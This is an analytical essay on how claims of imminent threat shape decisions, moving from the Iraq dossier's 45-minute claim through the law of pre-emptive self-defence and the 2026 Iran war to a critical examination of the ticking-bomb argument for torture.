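Brian Jones ran the section of the Defence Intelligence Staff that studied nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. On 17 September, his staff objected to the words "we judge", which introduced the 45-minute claim in the summary. They called this "rather strong since it is based on a single source" and proposed "intelligence suggests" instead. The JIC's staff refused, arguing that a judgement drew on everything they knew about Iraq's forces and could not be qualified in that way.

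Jones gave Hutton three reasons for the objection. The information was second-hand. It did not distinguish between chemical and biological weapons, although biological agents take so long to cause illness that firing them within 45 minutes would seldom matter. And the analysts had no supporting evidence, such as signs of recent production or field trials. Jones did not want the claim removed, and was willing to accept "indicates" in the main text. The dispute was about whether readers could tell that the claim depended on one report.

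Jones put these reservations in writing on 19 September. The next day, a chemical weapons expert on the team complained in a memo, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry (2016), that "It is not clear what is meant" by the 45-minute line. Anthony Cragg, the deputy chief of defence intelligence, decided that earlier discussions had settled the matter and did not raise it with Scarlett.

Jones's superiors also relied on a new SIS report about chemical weapons production that the team was not allowed to read. Cragg knew it existed but had not read it either. The Iraq Inquiry found it understandable that SIS wanted to protect a promising source, but concluded that the experts should have seen the report. SIS withdrew the report after the war.

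### What the 45 minutes measured

For an Iraqi attack, the time to harm had two parts:

time to harm = time until Saddam Hussein gives the order + time from the order to firing

The 45 minutes counted only from the moment Hussein gave the order. If he gave it a year later, the harm would be a year and 45 minutes away, and if he never gave it, there would be no attack.

Even as a readiness time, 45 minutes was unremarkable. Lord Butler, who led a review of the intelligence in 2004, noted that a well-organised military unit might hope to be faster. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Decision to go to War in Iraq* (2003) quotes the chemist Thomas Inch, who had worked at Britain's chemical defence laboratory: "If you are at war, all weapons have to be deployable fairly quickly."

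Readiness times matter to soldiers, who need to know how quickly to put on their masks, and the JIC wrote its assessment partly for military planners. A short readiness time also reduces a government's warning of an attack. A government that expected two days' notice might plan to stop the attack, but it would have little chance of doing so in 45 minutes. That could support a serious argument for acting early if there were also evidence that Hussein was likely to give the order.

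On 9 September, the JIC judged that Iraq was unlikely to use chemical or biological weapons before it was attacked. Drafts of the dossier partly reflected this view until 19 September, describing Hussein as prepared to use the weapons "if he believes his regime is under threat". Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, called this "a bit of a problem" because it supported the argument that Britain would only create a threat by attacking, and Scarlett then removed the condition.

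Scarlett testified that he removed it on his own professional judgement, because other reports suggested Hussein also valued the weapons for dominating his neighbours. That is a fair reason not to present self-defence as the only motive. But the published dossier gave the time from order to firing without the draft's clearest statement of what might prompt the order.

To apply the rule for deciding whether to wait, MPs needed to know *d*, the chance that a delay would let a disaster happen. For a delay of weeks or months, *d* depended almost entirely on how likely Hussein was to give the order in that time, so cutting the readiness time from two days to 45 minutes would barely change *d*. But the 45-minute figure made the danger feel near, and suggested that Iraq had loaded weapons close to its troops and a chain of command ready to use them. That suggestion was the more serious error, because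 Iraq turned out not to have such weapons.

### Headlines that nobody corrected

Elsewhere, the dossier warned that Iraq had kept missiles capable of reaching Cyprus, where Britain has military bases. On the morning of publication, a BBC reporter mentioned the missiles and the 45 minutes in the same sentence. The next day's *Sun* ran the headline "Brits 45 mins from doom".

Scarlett had understood the report to mean mortar shells or small-calibre weapons. He told Hutton that the launchers Iraq was most likely to use for chemical weapons had ranges of 20 to 40 kilometres. Those launchers could not have reached Cyprus, which is hundreds of kilometres from Iraq. Scarlett still objected to treating battlefield weapons as minor, with good reason, since chemical weapons had killed or wounded 20,000 Iranians in the war of the 1980s.

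Geoff Hoon, the Defence Secretary, had asked what weapons the claim covered, and officials had told him shells and similar munitions. He remembered the headlines but knew of no attempt to correct them. Asked why, he told Hutton that persuading newspapers to correct stories was a "generally frustrating process". Scarlett called the headlines "a fleeting moment" and pointed out that later coverage treated the dossier as sober and cautious. Blair said he had not known until after the war that the claim referred to battlefield weapons.

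People in Downing Street had seen the risk of overstatement. On 17 September, Powell wrote to Scarlett that the dossier "does nothing to demonstrate a threat, let alone an imminent threat", and that the government would need to make this clear at the launch. The first draft of Blair's foreword said that Hussein could not launch a nuclear attack on London or any other part of Britain, but the published version left this out. The Iraq Inquiry found no indication that Blair saw Powell's emails.

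Officials' silence after 25 September is harder to excuse than the drafting. Working quickly, they might not have noticed that a phrase was ambiguous, but they could see from the headlines how people were misreading it. They could have issued a short statement that the figure referred to battlefield munitions without revealing any secrets. Their silence is fair evidence that the claim was presented misleadingly, though it does not show that anyone planned the misunderstanding.

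### How much the claim mattered to the vote

Jack Straw, the Foreign Secretary, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the claim was "scarcely mentioned" in the many debates before the war. Blair did not use it in his speech opening the debate of 18 March. Butler's review found that the dossier drew more attention after the war than before it. This suggests that the figure had little direct effect on the vote, which the government won by 412 to 149.

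In response to Straw, the committee reasonably asked why, if the claim was so unimportant, the dossier included it four times and Blair highlighted it when presenting the dossier to the House. MPs could also have got the impression that Iraq had weapons ready to use without ever repeating the 45-minute figure. Nobody can measure that effect now, and many governments already believed that Iraq had such weapons.

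The time pressure on MPs in March came from the American military timetable. The Iraq Inquiry's executive summary describes the timing of military action as "entirely driven by the US Administration". At the end of January, Blair had accepted a mid-March date. By the time MPs voted, the United States had given Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq. The Cabinet had decided to join the invasion only the day before the vote.

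UN weapons inspectors were meanwhile reporting that Iraq's co-operation was imperfect but improving. The inquiry concluded that diplomatic options remained and that war was not yet a last resort. If Britain had refused to take part at that stage, it would have broken with its main ally on the eve of an invasion. Decisions in Washington and London had created that difficulty, and the speed at which Iraq could fire a shell had no bearing on it.

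### What the inquiries found

The Foreign Affairs Committee reported first, in July 2003. It concluded that a claim from a single, uncorroborated source had not deserved such prominence, but that ministers had not misled Parliament. The government had refused to let the committee question Scarlett or see the intelligence papers for itself.

Hutton's inquiry had a narrow purpose. In May 2003 the BBC reporter Andrew Gilligan had alleged on air that the government "probably knew" the 45-minute figure was wrong before publishing it. Kelly, who had spoken to Gilligan, died that July. In January 2004 Hutton concluded that the allegation was unfounded, because SIS had regarded its source as reliable. The claim was missing from early drafts only because the report had not yet arrived.

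Hutton also thought it proper for Scarlett to accept suggestions from Downing Street that fitted the intelligence, though Blair's wish for a strong dossier might have "subconsciously influenced" the JIC. But he considered it outside the inquiry's terms to decide whether the intelligence was reliable or whether the dossier should have distinguished battlefield weapons from long-range ones. The government could therefore be innocent of Gilligan's charge and still have misled the public about what the 45-minute figure meant.

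The Butler review examined the intelligence and concluded in July 2004 that the JIC should not have put the claim in its assessment or the dossier without stating what it was believed to refer to. The omission had raised suspicions that officials included the claim for its "eye-catching character". Butler thought Jones had been right to raise concerns, and called it a "serious weakness" that the dossier did not make the JIC's warnings about thin intelligence clear enough. The review found no evidence of deliberate distortion or culpable negligence in the JIC's assessments.

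Blair (2004) responded in the Commons the same day: "No one lied. No one made up the intelligence." He said the dossier was a response to demands from Parliament and the press, and that it made the case for enforcing UN resolutions rather than for war. He took personal responsibility for any errors in presentation, and asked how people would have judged him if he had ignored the intelligence and the threat had proved real.

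Michael Howard, the Conservative leader, who had supported the war, replied that the JIC's "qualified judgments became his unqualified certainties". The JIC had called its intelligence "sporadic and patchy" in March 2002, but Blair described it to MPs that September as "extensive, detailed and authoritative". The inquiries support Blair against the charge of invention, but Howard was right about the missing caveats, and Blair conceded that the evidence had been "less certain and less well founded than was stated at the time".

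SIS had recently met the sub-source of the report behind the claim for the first time and come to doubt his reliability. *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, another section of the Iraq Inquiry's report, records that Straw wrote in June 2004 that the news seemed to "drive a coach and horses" through the claim. On 12 October the Foreign Office minister Baroness Symons (2004) announced that SIS had formally withdrawn that line of reporting.

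The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, distinguished Blair's beliefs from the JIC's conclusions in its 2016 report. Blair's foreword to the dossier called Iraq "a current and serious threat to the UK national interest", but the JIC had judged Iraq's capabilities and intentions to be limited and focused on its region and internal enemies. The inquiry also found that the dossier overstated the evidence for chemical weapons production. It found no evidence that Downing Street had improperly influenced the text.

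### The American "mushroom cloud"

President Bush repeated the British 45-minute figure in a radio address on 28 September 2002, but his main argument for acting quickly was about nuclear weapons. In Cincinnati on 7 October, he said Americans could not wait for final proof, a smoking gun "that could come in the form of a mushroom cloud". The House of Representatives authorised force against Iraq on 10 October by 296 to 133, and the Senate did so early the next day by 77 to 23.

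Bush's image contained no estimate of time. It made waiting for proof sound like waiting for the explosion, in keeping with the doctrine of pre-emption that the White House had published in September. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the joint assessment of the American agencies, most agencies judged that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it, and that it could build one within several months to a year if it obtained enough weapons-grade material from abroad. The State Department's analysts doubted that Iraq had restarted a full weapons programme.

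Even the shortest of these estimates left Congress more than a few days to debate. Supporters of a quick vote argued more convincingly that a united Congress would help Bush persuade the UN to send inspectors back. The Security Council did pass a tough resolution in November. But Congress could have backed that effort and postponed the decision on war, and the invasion did not begin until March.

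In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that most of the estimate's main judgements were overstated or lacked support in the underlying intelligence. It found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change them. A second report, in June 2008, compared the administration's speeches with the intelligence it had received. The committee found that statements about a nuclear programme generally matched that intelligence but left out substantial disagreements among the agencies. Members of Congress could have read about those disagreements in the classified estimate before they voted, but few appear to have read it in full.

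## What counts as an imminent threat

Under the traditional law of self-defence, a state may strike first only if an attack on it is imminent, meaning about to begin. Under this rule, the possibility that Iraq would build a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade did not justify attacking it in 2003.

Lawyers and ethicists have two reasons for requiring that a threat be imminent. An attack that is about to begin usually leaves evidence, such as fuelled missiles or orders to fire, so the defender doesn't have to guess what an enemy might someday want. There is also no longer time for talks, sanctions or better defences to work. But imminence is only a rough sign that the threat is real and that no alternative to force remains. Troops may be able to escape an attack due tomorrow by moving out of range, while an attack due in two years may already be impossible to stop peacefully. Governments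 that want a looser rule usually argue from the second kind of case.

The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The United States and some other countries take this to include an imminent attack, but the law is not settled even on that point.

### How governments loosened the requirement

The classic test of imminence comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. In letters exchanged in 1841 and 1842, Secretary of State Daniel Webster insisted that Britain show a "necessity of self-defence" that left "no choice of means" and no time to deliberate. *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*, an analysis in the American law and policy journal Just Security, quotes both phrases. The British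 envoy accepted the standard but argued that Britain had met it.

The United States still took a strict view in 1981, when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor at Osirak. It joined a unanimous Security Council resolution condemning the raid. It said it did so because nobody had shown that Iraq was planning an attack, and the "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not enough.

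Bush's National Security Strategy of September 2002 argued that the idea of imminence had to change, because terrorists and hostile states with hidden weapons would not mass armies at a border before attacking. It concluded that the United States might have to act without knowing when or where an attack would come. Just Security describes the doctrine as allowing force before a threat was "fully formed", even if the probability of an attack was "relatively low".

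In a 2011 white paper, the Justice Department considered when the government could kill an American citizen abroad who was a senior leader of al-Qaeda. The department said the threat had to be "imminent" but did not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. It reasoned that such leaders were always planning attacks and that the government might have few chances to stop them. This was narrower than Bush's doctrine, since it applied to members of a group that had already attacked the United States, but it still allowed a threat to count as imminent without being close in time.

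Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, went further in 2016, saying that once a state had lawfully used force against an armed group, it did not have to reassess imminence before each new action while hostilities continued. In April 2026 the State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* applied the same principle to a war with another state, Iran.

### The last window of opportunity

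Suppose a hostile government is two years from building a nuclear weapon. In two weeks it will move the work under a mountain, where no bomb can reach it, but serious negotiations would take six months. If the defender waits until an attack is imminent in the ordinary sense, it will have lost the means to prevent one.

Let *T* be the time to harm, *W* the time until the last effective means of prevention disappears, and *P* the time that peaceful alternatives need. The two readings of imminence are then:

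- strict reading: force may be justified if *T* < *P*
- last-window reading: force may be justified if *W* < *P*

In the example, *T* is 24 months, *P* is six months and *W* is half a month. Under the strict reading, the defender must wait, but under the last-window reading, it may strike. Talks might still succeed after the move, but if they failed, the defender would have no other option.

This argument is strong because it starts from the purpose of the imminence requirement. If imminence matters because it shows that no alternative is left, a threat should count as imminent when the alternatives run out, which may be long before the explosion. The State Department writes of Iran that "the last effective opportunity to defend a civilian population" from a nuclear attack would come before Iran had the weapon.

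*W* depends heavily on the defender's circumstances, including the bombs it owns, the readiness of its allies, the current state of the enemy's air defences and the losses it will accept. Some military option is nearly always about to get harder, so a government that wants to attack can usually find a closing window to justify attacking when it is convenient.

The other reason for requiring imminence was to show that the threat is real. The last-window reading doesn't do this, because a closing window is not evidence that anyone plans to attack. If there is a 50 percent chance that the government in the example finishes its weapon, and a 2 percent chance that it would then use it, the defender is going to war over a 1 percent risk. The enemy can use the same reasoning. If it expects an air raid next month, it also has a last window in which to destroy the bombers.

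A narrower version withstands these objections. It would require the government to name the event that will end its chance to prevent the attack, and to give separate evidence that the enemy intends to attack, not just that it can.

### The changing reasons for attacking Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit more than 1,000 targets in two days. Congress had not authorised the war. Over the next week, American officials gave several different accounts of what had been imminent.

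On the first day of the war, officials told reporters of signs that Iran might strike American forces in the region, "perhaps preemptively". According to the Arms Control Association, an official on a press call made clear that there was no imminent nuclear weapons threat. But on 1 March the White House called the war a campaign to eliminate "the imminent nuclear threat posed by the Iranian regime".

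That same Sunday, Pentagon officials briefed congressional staff behind closed doors for more than 90 minutes. Two people familiar with the briefings told Reuters that the officials had acknowledged having no intelligence that Iran planned to attack American forces first. *Pentagon tells Congress no sign that Iran was going to attack US* (Stewart and Pamuk, 2026) reports that the officials instead described Iran's missiles and allied militias as an imminent threat. Those were long-standing capabilities, the kind of evidence the United States had rejected as insufficient in 1981. Trump had also argued that Iran would soon have a missile able to reach the United States, but sources familiar with the intelligence reports told Reuters that the reports did not support his claim.

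Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a new explanation on 2 March. "There absolutely was an imminent threat," Rubio told reporters, as quoted in ABC News' *Rubio says US struck Iran fearing it would retaliate for Israeli attack* (2026). The administration had expected Israel to attack Iran, and believed that Iran would then "immediately come after us". Like the 45 minutes in the Iraq dossier, this timed the danger from a trigger:

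time to harm = time until Israel attacks + time until Iran retaliates

The second term may well have been short, but the first depended on Israel, an American ally. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* examines the argument through three imaginary people. Isabella plans to attack Ira, who threatens to shoot Usa if Isabella attacks. If Usa has no part in the plan and Isabella's attack would be lawful, Usa might in theory be entitled to shoot Ira first. If Usa helped plan the attack, she has to withdraw her help and try to restrain Isabella before she can claim that force is necessary. The United States and Israel had planned their strikes together for months.

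The next day, Trump weakened a possible defence of Rubio, that Israel might have gone ahead alone and left American troops exposed. Asked whether Israel had forced his hand, he said, "I might have forced their hand." In Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Friedrich Merz of Germany* (2026), he said of Iran that "it was my opinion that they were going to attack first", based on how negotiations were going. He also cited Iranian missiles that had been aimed at neighbouring countries "for a long period of time", which is evidence of preparation but not of a coming attack.

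Other official statements gave no timeframe. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described the war as an answer to "47 years of Iranian belligerence", as Good Morning America reported. In his formal notice to Congress, excerpted in *Report 20260302A* (2026), Trump said the threat had become "untenable". On 10 March the United States told the UN Security Council that it was defending itself and Israel in an existing armed conflict (McBrien, 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*).

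In its memorandum of 21 April, the State Department developed that argument and said that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". It argued that the war was part of a conflict that had continued at least since American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025. The administration's fullest legal defence of the war therefore did not need the claim its officials had made most often in the first week, though the department did not concede that no attack was imminent.

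The memorandum argued that the ceasefire of June 2025 had not ended the conflict, because it lacked "stability" and "permanence". Ten days later, on 1 May, Trump faced a legal deadline to get approval from Congress, and wrote to Congress that a ceasefire less than a month old meant hostilities had "terminated". Both statements could be correct, because an armed conflict in international law and "hostilities" in an American statute are different things. But each interpretation freed the administration from a requirement, first to show imminence and then to get a vote in Congress.

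According to Just Security, most international lawyers who wrote about the 2026 strikes on Iran in the first days thought they were illegal, because Iran had neither attacked nor been about to attack. Even Michael Schmitt, who had been open to defending Israel's June 2025 strikes as anticipatory self-defence, saw no similar justification in 2026.

### Kent, Gabbard and the cost of waiting

Joe Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned on 17 March, writing that "Iran posed no imminent threat to our nation". He blamed the war on pressure from Israel and its American lobby, which Trump denied. Trump called Kent "weak on security" and Iran "a tremendous threat". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Iran had been very close to a nuclear capability and was building missiles faster than anyone in the region could match. If Trump had waited, Johnson said, "we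 would have mass casualties of Americans" (Kim, 2026, *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent threat*).

Kent's resignation is weaker evidence than Kent's job title suggests. Kent's agency studied terrorism, not nuclear programmes, and the letter's claim about Israel concerned motives. Johnson said Kent "wasn't in those briefings", and Iran International reports that an unnamed senior official told Fox News the administration had cut Kent out of the president's intelligence briefings months before. The official had an obvious interest in discrediting Kent, but if the claim is true, Kent may not have seen the evidence in question.

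Johnson's claim that waiting would have led to American casualties is plausible if Israel was certain to attack, since Iran would probably have fired at American bases, and striking first did destroy some of Iran's missiles. But if Washington could have held Israel back, waiting might have led to no American deaths at all. Striking first also led to American casualties, with three troops dead and five seriously wounded by 1 March. Johnson did not say how soon the casualties from waiting would have come, so nobody can say whether there was time for a vote in Congress.

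The day after Kent resigned, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee. She said in her written statement that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had not tried to rebuild it since. Under questioning, she confirmed that this was the intelligence agencies' assessment and added that Iran still intended to rebuild. Senator Jon Ossoff then asked whether the agencies had assessed that there was an imminent nuclear threat. Gabbard answered that only the president could "determine what is and is not an imminent threat", according to his office's transcript, *Sen. Ossoff Presses Director of National Intelligence on Imminent Threat*. ABC News' *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump* (2026) reported that she repeated this to a House committee the next day.

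### What remains disputed or secret

Gabbard's written assessment is hard to reconcile with the White House's claim of an "imminent nuclear threat". The best counter-argument is that Iran could be dangerous without new enrichment plants. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, said Iranian negotiators had boasted of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for eleven bombs. Such a stock could let Iran build a weapon sooner, but it doesn't show that Iran had decided to build one, let alone use it. On the public evidence, the White House overstated how imminent the threat was, though that evidence doesn't establish whether officials knew they were doing so.

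The reported admission that officials had no intelligence of a planned Iranian first strike is less certain, because it comes from two anonymous sources. Even if the report is accurate, a lack of intelligence does not prove that Iran had no such plan. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said on 17 March that Trump had "strong and compelling evidence" of a coming Iranian attack. The administration has not published it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it exists.

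The two sides also disagree about whether diplomacy had failed. The State Department calls the negotiations "fruitless". Omani mediators said shortly before the attack that technical talks would continue the following week. The talks might well have collapsed, but the planned meeting is evidence that at least one alternative to force remained.

Much of the rest is classified. Rubio reportedly made the argument about Israeli action in a secret briefing for congressional leaders before the war. At the hearing on 18 March, officials deferred some questions to a closed session, including whether Russia was giving Iran intelligence. Senator Mark Kelly complained that he could not find out whether the White House had even asked for analysis of how Iran might respond, according to the transcript of CNN's *Inside Politics* (2026). Secrecy about sources is reasonable, but it is harder to see how a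 yes or no answer to Kelly's question would endanger anyone.

### Who should judge

Gabbard's answer is partly defensible, because intelligence agencies don't decide when to go to war and "imminent" is a legal term as well as a factual one. Leavitt argued that the Constitution and the voters had given the final judgement to the president alone. But Gabbard could have addressed how soon an attack was likely and how sure analysts were, which are matters of fact, without using the word "imminent". Stephen Marrin, who directs an intelligence analysis programme at James Madison University, told Jacobson that judging the imminence of a threat was "absolutely" the agencies' responsibility (*Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats*, 2026).

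Analysts should estimate how soon the harm would occur, and in a real emergency the president should decide whether that leaves enough time to consult Congress. If a threat is imminent because the president has determined that it is, no evidence could show the claim to be false. O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, attributes the failure over Iran to the president's decisions rather than the agencies' analysis.

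Congress can't judge whether a threat is imminent if it hears about it too late. Before the attack, Rubio briefed seven of the eight congressional leaders entitled to such notice, according to Sen. Warner's office (2026). Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said afterwards there had been no imminent threat. The administration evidently had time to tell a few legislators, but that doesn't prove it had time for a public debate, which would have warned Iran.

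After the bombing began, the need for surprise no longer justified avoiding a vote in Congress. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must end hostilities within 60 days of reporting them unless Congress approves them, though the deadline can be extended to 90 days. On 30 April, the Senate rejected a sixth attempt to halt the war. The next day, Trump declared that hostilities had ended (Jalonick, Groves and Kim, 2026, *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply*), though the US Navy was still blockading Iranian oil tankers. On 7 May, American aircraft struck Qeshm port and Bandar Abbas. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026) said the strikes did not restart the war.

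On 23 June the Senate adopted a House-passed resolution, the first measure against the Iran war to clear both chambers. CBS News called it symbolic in *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump*. A resolution of this kind never goes to the president for signature, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 many lawyers have doubted that it can bind him. In *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, published in July, Finucane and Bridgeman (2026) accused Trump of defying the resolution.

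The Senate rejected another resolution by 50 votes to 49 on 24 September, according to Reuters' *US Senate rejects Democratic-led resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers* (2026). Four Republicans supported it and one Democrat opposed it. DeCamp's *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026), on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, notes that this did not cancel the June measure. On 19 November the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a further resolution. The House had passed it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*. It would have ordered American forces out of hostilities with Iran, except to defend the United States, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026).

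These votes don't show that the Senate found the threat imminent in February. By the autumn, senators were deciding whether to withdraw from a war already under way, and a senator could oppose withdrawal while believing the original claim was false.

American courts seldom decide whether a foreign threat justified force. In 2000 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by 31 members of Congress over the bombing of Yugoslavia, ruling that they had no standing to sue. Judges are more willing to examine emergency powers used at home, where someone who has lost money or liberty can ask a court to restore it.

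## The ticking-bomb argument for torture

A court can release a prisoner or order the return of money, but it can't undo torture. The UN Convention against Torture bans it without exception, even in war or a public emergency. The best-known case for an exception is the ticking-bomb argument, that torture is permissible, or should be lawful, because it could be the only way to stop an attack due within hours. The argument depends on the shortage of time, because with a few more days the police could question the prisoner lawfully, search for the bomb or move people away from it.

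### Levin's bomb and Dershowitz's warrants

In *The Case for Torture* (1982), the philosopher Michael Levin imagines a terrorist who has hidden an atomic bomb in Manhattan, set to explode at noon on 4 July. The police catch him at 10 a.m. that day, but he won't reveal where the bomb is. If they wait for his lawyer and arraign him, millions of people will die. Levin considers torture "morally mandatory" in this case and calls refusing to use it moral cowardice.

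Levin then argues that anyone who accepts torture in the Manhattan case has agreed to weigh innocent lives against the means of saving them, so the same reasoning must also cover a bomb on an airliner with 300 passengers, or 100, or ten. He asked four mothers whether they would approve of torturing kidnappers to get their own newborns back, and all four said yes. But he would let officials torture only to save innocent people, never to punish or to obtain a confession, and only when the prisoner is obviously guilty.

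In *Tortured Reasoning*, the Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz (2004) writes that he opposes torture "as a normative matter", but believes that the United States was already using nonlethal torture in secret and would certainly use it if mass murder seemed imminent. He asks whether, if officials are going to torture anyway, it is better to leave the decision to unaccountable low-level interrogators or to make them get a warrant from a judge first. In *The Torture Warrant*, Dershowitz (2004) adds that he would reconsider the idea if warrants led to more torture, because their purpose is to reduce it.

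Levin's argument fails if torture is never right. Dershowitz's argument could survive that, but it fails if warrants would make torture more common.

### Six premises

To get from the imagined bomb to a power that real officials may use, a defender needs six premises:

1. An attack is due soon.
2. The captive knows how to stop it.
3. Torture will make the captive tell the truth in time.
4. There is time to act on the answer.
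5. Nothing else would work.
6. Officials can confine torture to cases like this one.

The argument also has a moral premise, that saving enough lives can justify torturing someone. The first five premises are true in Levin's story because he wrote it that way. In *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"*, Scheppele objects that real officials would wonder whether there was a bomb at all. The philosopher David Luban made a longer list of what interrogators would have to know, and in *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb* (2008) he calls the chance of every item being true "vanishingly slight".

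People seem to respond to the certainty in the story. When Dershowitz asked audiences after September 2001 who would support nonlethal torture in a ticking-bomb case, almost every hand went up. In a January 2005 poll that Scheppele cites, 59 percent of Americans opposed torturing known terrorists, even if the terrorists knew details of future attacks. The poll question did not involve a bomb about to explode. The comparison is rough, since a lecture audience is not a random sample and news of American abuses at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq had come out in between.

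### Whether an attack is coming and the prisoner can stop it

Defenders of the argument often cite a 1995 case in the Philippines, where police tortured a bomb-maker and, by the usual account, learned of a plot to blow up eleven American airliners. Luban (2005), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, accepts the account but points out that the torture went on for weeks, and that the police had begun with only vague reports of threats to the Pope. They knew nothing of the airliners, so saving the passengers can't have been their reason. They would have tortured him even if there had been no plot and he had nothing to tell them. Much of the plan was also on a laptop they had seized from his flat.

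A defender of the argument can reply that officials never have certainty. A police officer may shoot a man who seems to be drawing a gun, even without proof that it is loaded. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty before every use of force. But the officer can see the man's hand, while an interrogator has to infer both the attack and the prisoner's knowledge of it, often from the same informant.

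Levin thought the guilty would be easy to identify because terrorists want publicity and seize planes in front of television cameras. But hijackers shown on television are not yet in custody, and the footage can't show which member of a group knows where a bomb is. Buha notes in *Rule Utilitarian and Deontologist Perspectives on Comparisons of Torture and Killing* that armed groups keep their plans from most of their own members. States also detain the wrong people. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2014 that at least 26 of the 119 people held in the CIA's secret prisons had not met the agency's own standard for detention.

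In one well-documented case, the police did have the right man. In September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student in Frankfurt, kidnapped an 11-year-old boy, Jakob von Metzler, and demanded a ransom from the family. The police identified Gäfgen when he collected the money and arrested him later that day, but he misled them about where the boy was. The next morning the deputy police chief, Wolfgang Daschner, believing Jakob might still be alive and in danger, had a detective threaten Gäfgen with severe pain. Within minutes Gäfgen told them where to look. The police found the boy's body there, because Gäfgen had killed him before sending the ransom demand.

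Gäfgen was guilty, he knew the answer, and the threat made him give it. The police honestly believed that someone could still prevent the harm, but they were wrong, and this was the one thing they had no way of knowing. A German court convicted Daschner and the detective in 2004 but imposed only suspended fines. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the threat was inhuman treatment, though not severe enough to be torture, and that no motive could excuse it, even the wish to save a child. The judges also found the officers' punishment too light to deter others. They left Gäfgen's murder conviction in place because he had confessed again at his trial.

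### Whether torture would work in time

The Frankfurt case counts against the claim that coercion never produces the truth. A better objection to the ticking-bomb argument is that a deadline helps the prisoner, who has only to stay silent or lie until the bomb explodes. Interrogators can't easily tell a false answer from a true one. Defenders reply that some answers are quick to check, since police can search an address for a bomb. That works for a single object in a single place, but less well for the names and plans that interrogators usually want. Checking false addresses also uses up time, which was supposedly too short to try anything other than torture.

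The political scientist Ron Hassner studied the archives of the Spanish Inquisition and found that torture sometimes yielded accurate information. But the inquisitors worked slowly, over months or years, and compared what prisoners said with evidence they already held. Hassner calls the ticking bomb a myth that distracts people from how states actually torture. If the Inquisition is a guide, torture is least reliable in the emergency that is supposed to justify it. A sixteenth-century court is an imperfect guide to a modern police force, though, and good evidence of any kind is scarce because states hide what they do.

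Even a true answer may come too late to use, because a group that learns of a member's capture can change its plans. In Argentina under the military government of the 1970s, Luban reports, guerrilla cells fled once a member had been missing for 48 hours, so the security forces had two days to get information from each captive. That deadline was real, but every arrest created one, whether or not an attack was planned. One of the regime's generals, Albano Harguindeguy, defended torture with the story of a bomb about to kill 200 people in an apartment building.

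The time conditions fit together in a simple way. With *T* again standing for the time to harm, let *Q* be the time torture would need to produce the truth, *N* the time lawful methods would need, and *A* the time needed to act on the answer. Torture can make the difference only if

*Q* + *A* < *T* < *N* + *A*

Suppose that torture would take six hours to work, lawful methods would take 24, and reaching and disarming the bomb would take another two. If the bomb is due to explode in 12 hours, torture could matter, because police could disarm the bomb after eight hours if they used torture, but only after 26 if they used lawful methods. In Levin's story the police have two hours, all of which they would need to reach and disarm the bomb. If they had five days, lawful methods would be fast enough. The argument for torture therefore works only if the deadline is neither too short nor too long,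 and if officials can tell this without knowing *Q* or *N*.

### Whether nothing else would work

The Senate study provides the most direct evidence on this premise. Its staff examined 20 of the cases the CIA had most often cited as successes of its coercive interrogations, and rejected the agency's account of all of them. In some, they found no link between the claimed success and anything a prisoner had said during or after coercion. In others, they found that the CIA already had the information or could have got it elsewhere. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, said the committee had never found a real ticking-bomb case in the CIA's records.

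The CIA replied that its interrogations had produced intelligence that helped stop attacks and save lives, though it admitted that some of its claims had been inaccurate. Republicans on the committee disputed the findings and complained that the staff had interviewed none of the officers involved. The staff had relied on more than six million pages of the agency's own documents. Those documents are strong evidence of what the CIA knew and when, but weaker evidence of what a prisoner would have done under different treatment.

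The CIA took no position on whether other methods would have obtained the same information, calling the answer unknowable. That is a reasonable position for a historian, but it weakens the ticking-bomb argument. If the agency couldn't tell years later, with access to all its files, an interrogator with only hours to act could not have known that nothing else would work.

The agency did not always seem to think it had only hours to stop an attack. In the summer of 2002, CIA officers were seeking approval to coerce Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner they believed was withholding information about planned attacks. According to the study, they left him in isolation for 47 days and asked him no questions. They may have been waiting for lawyers and preparing a new approach, but officers who expected an attack within hours would probably have kept questioning him.

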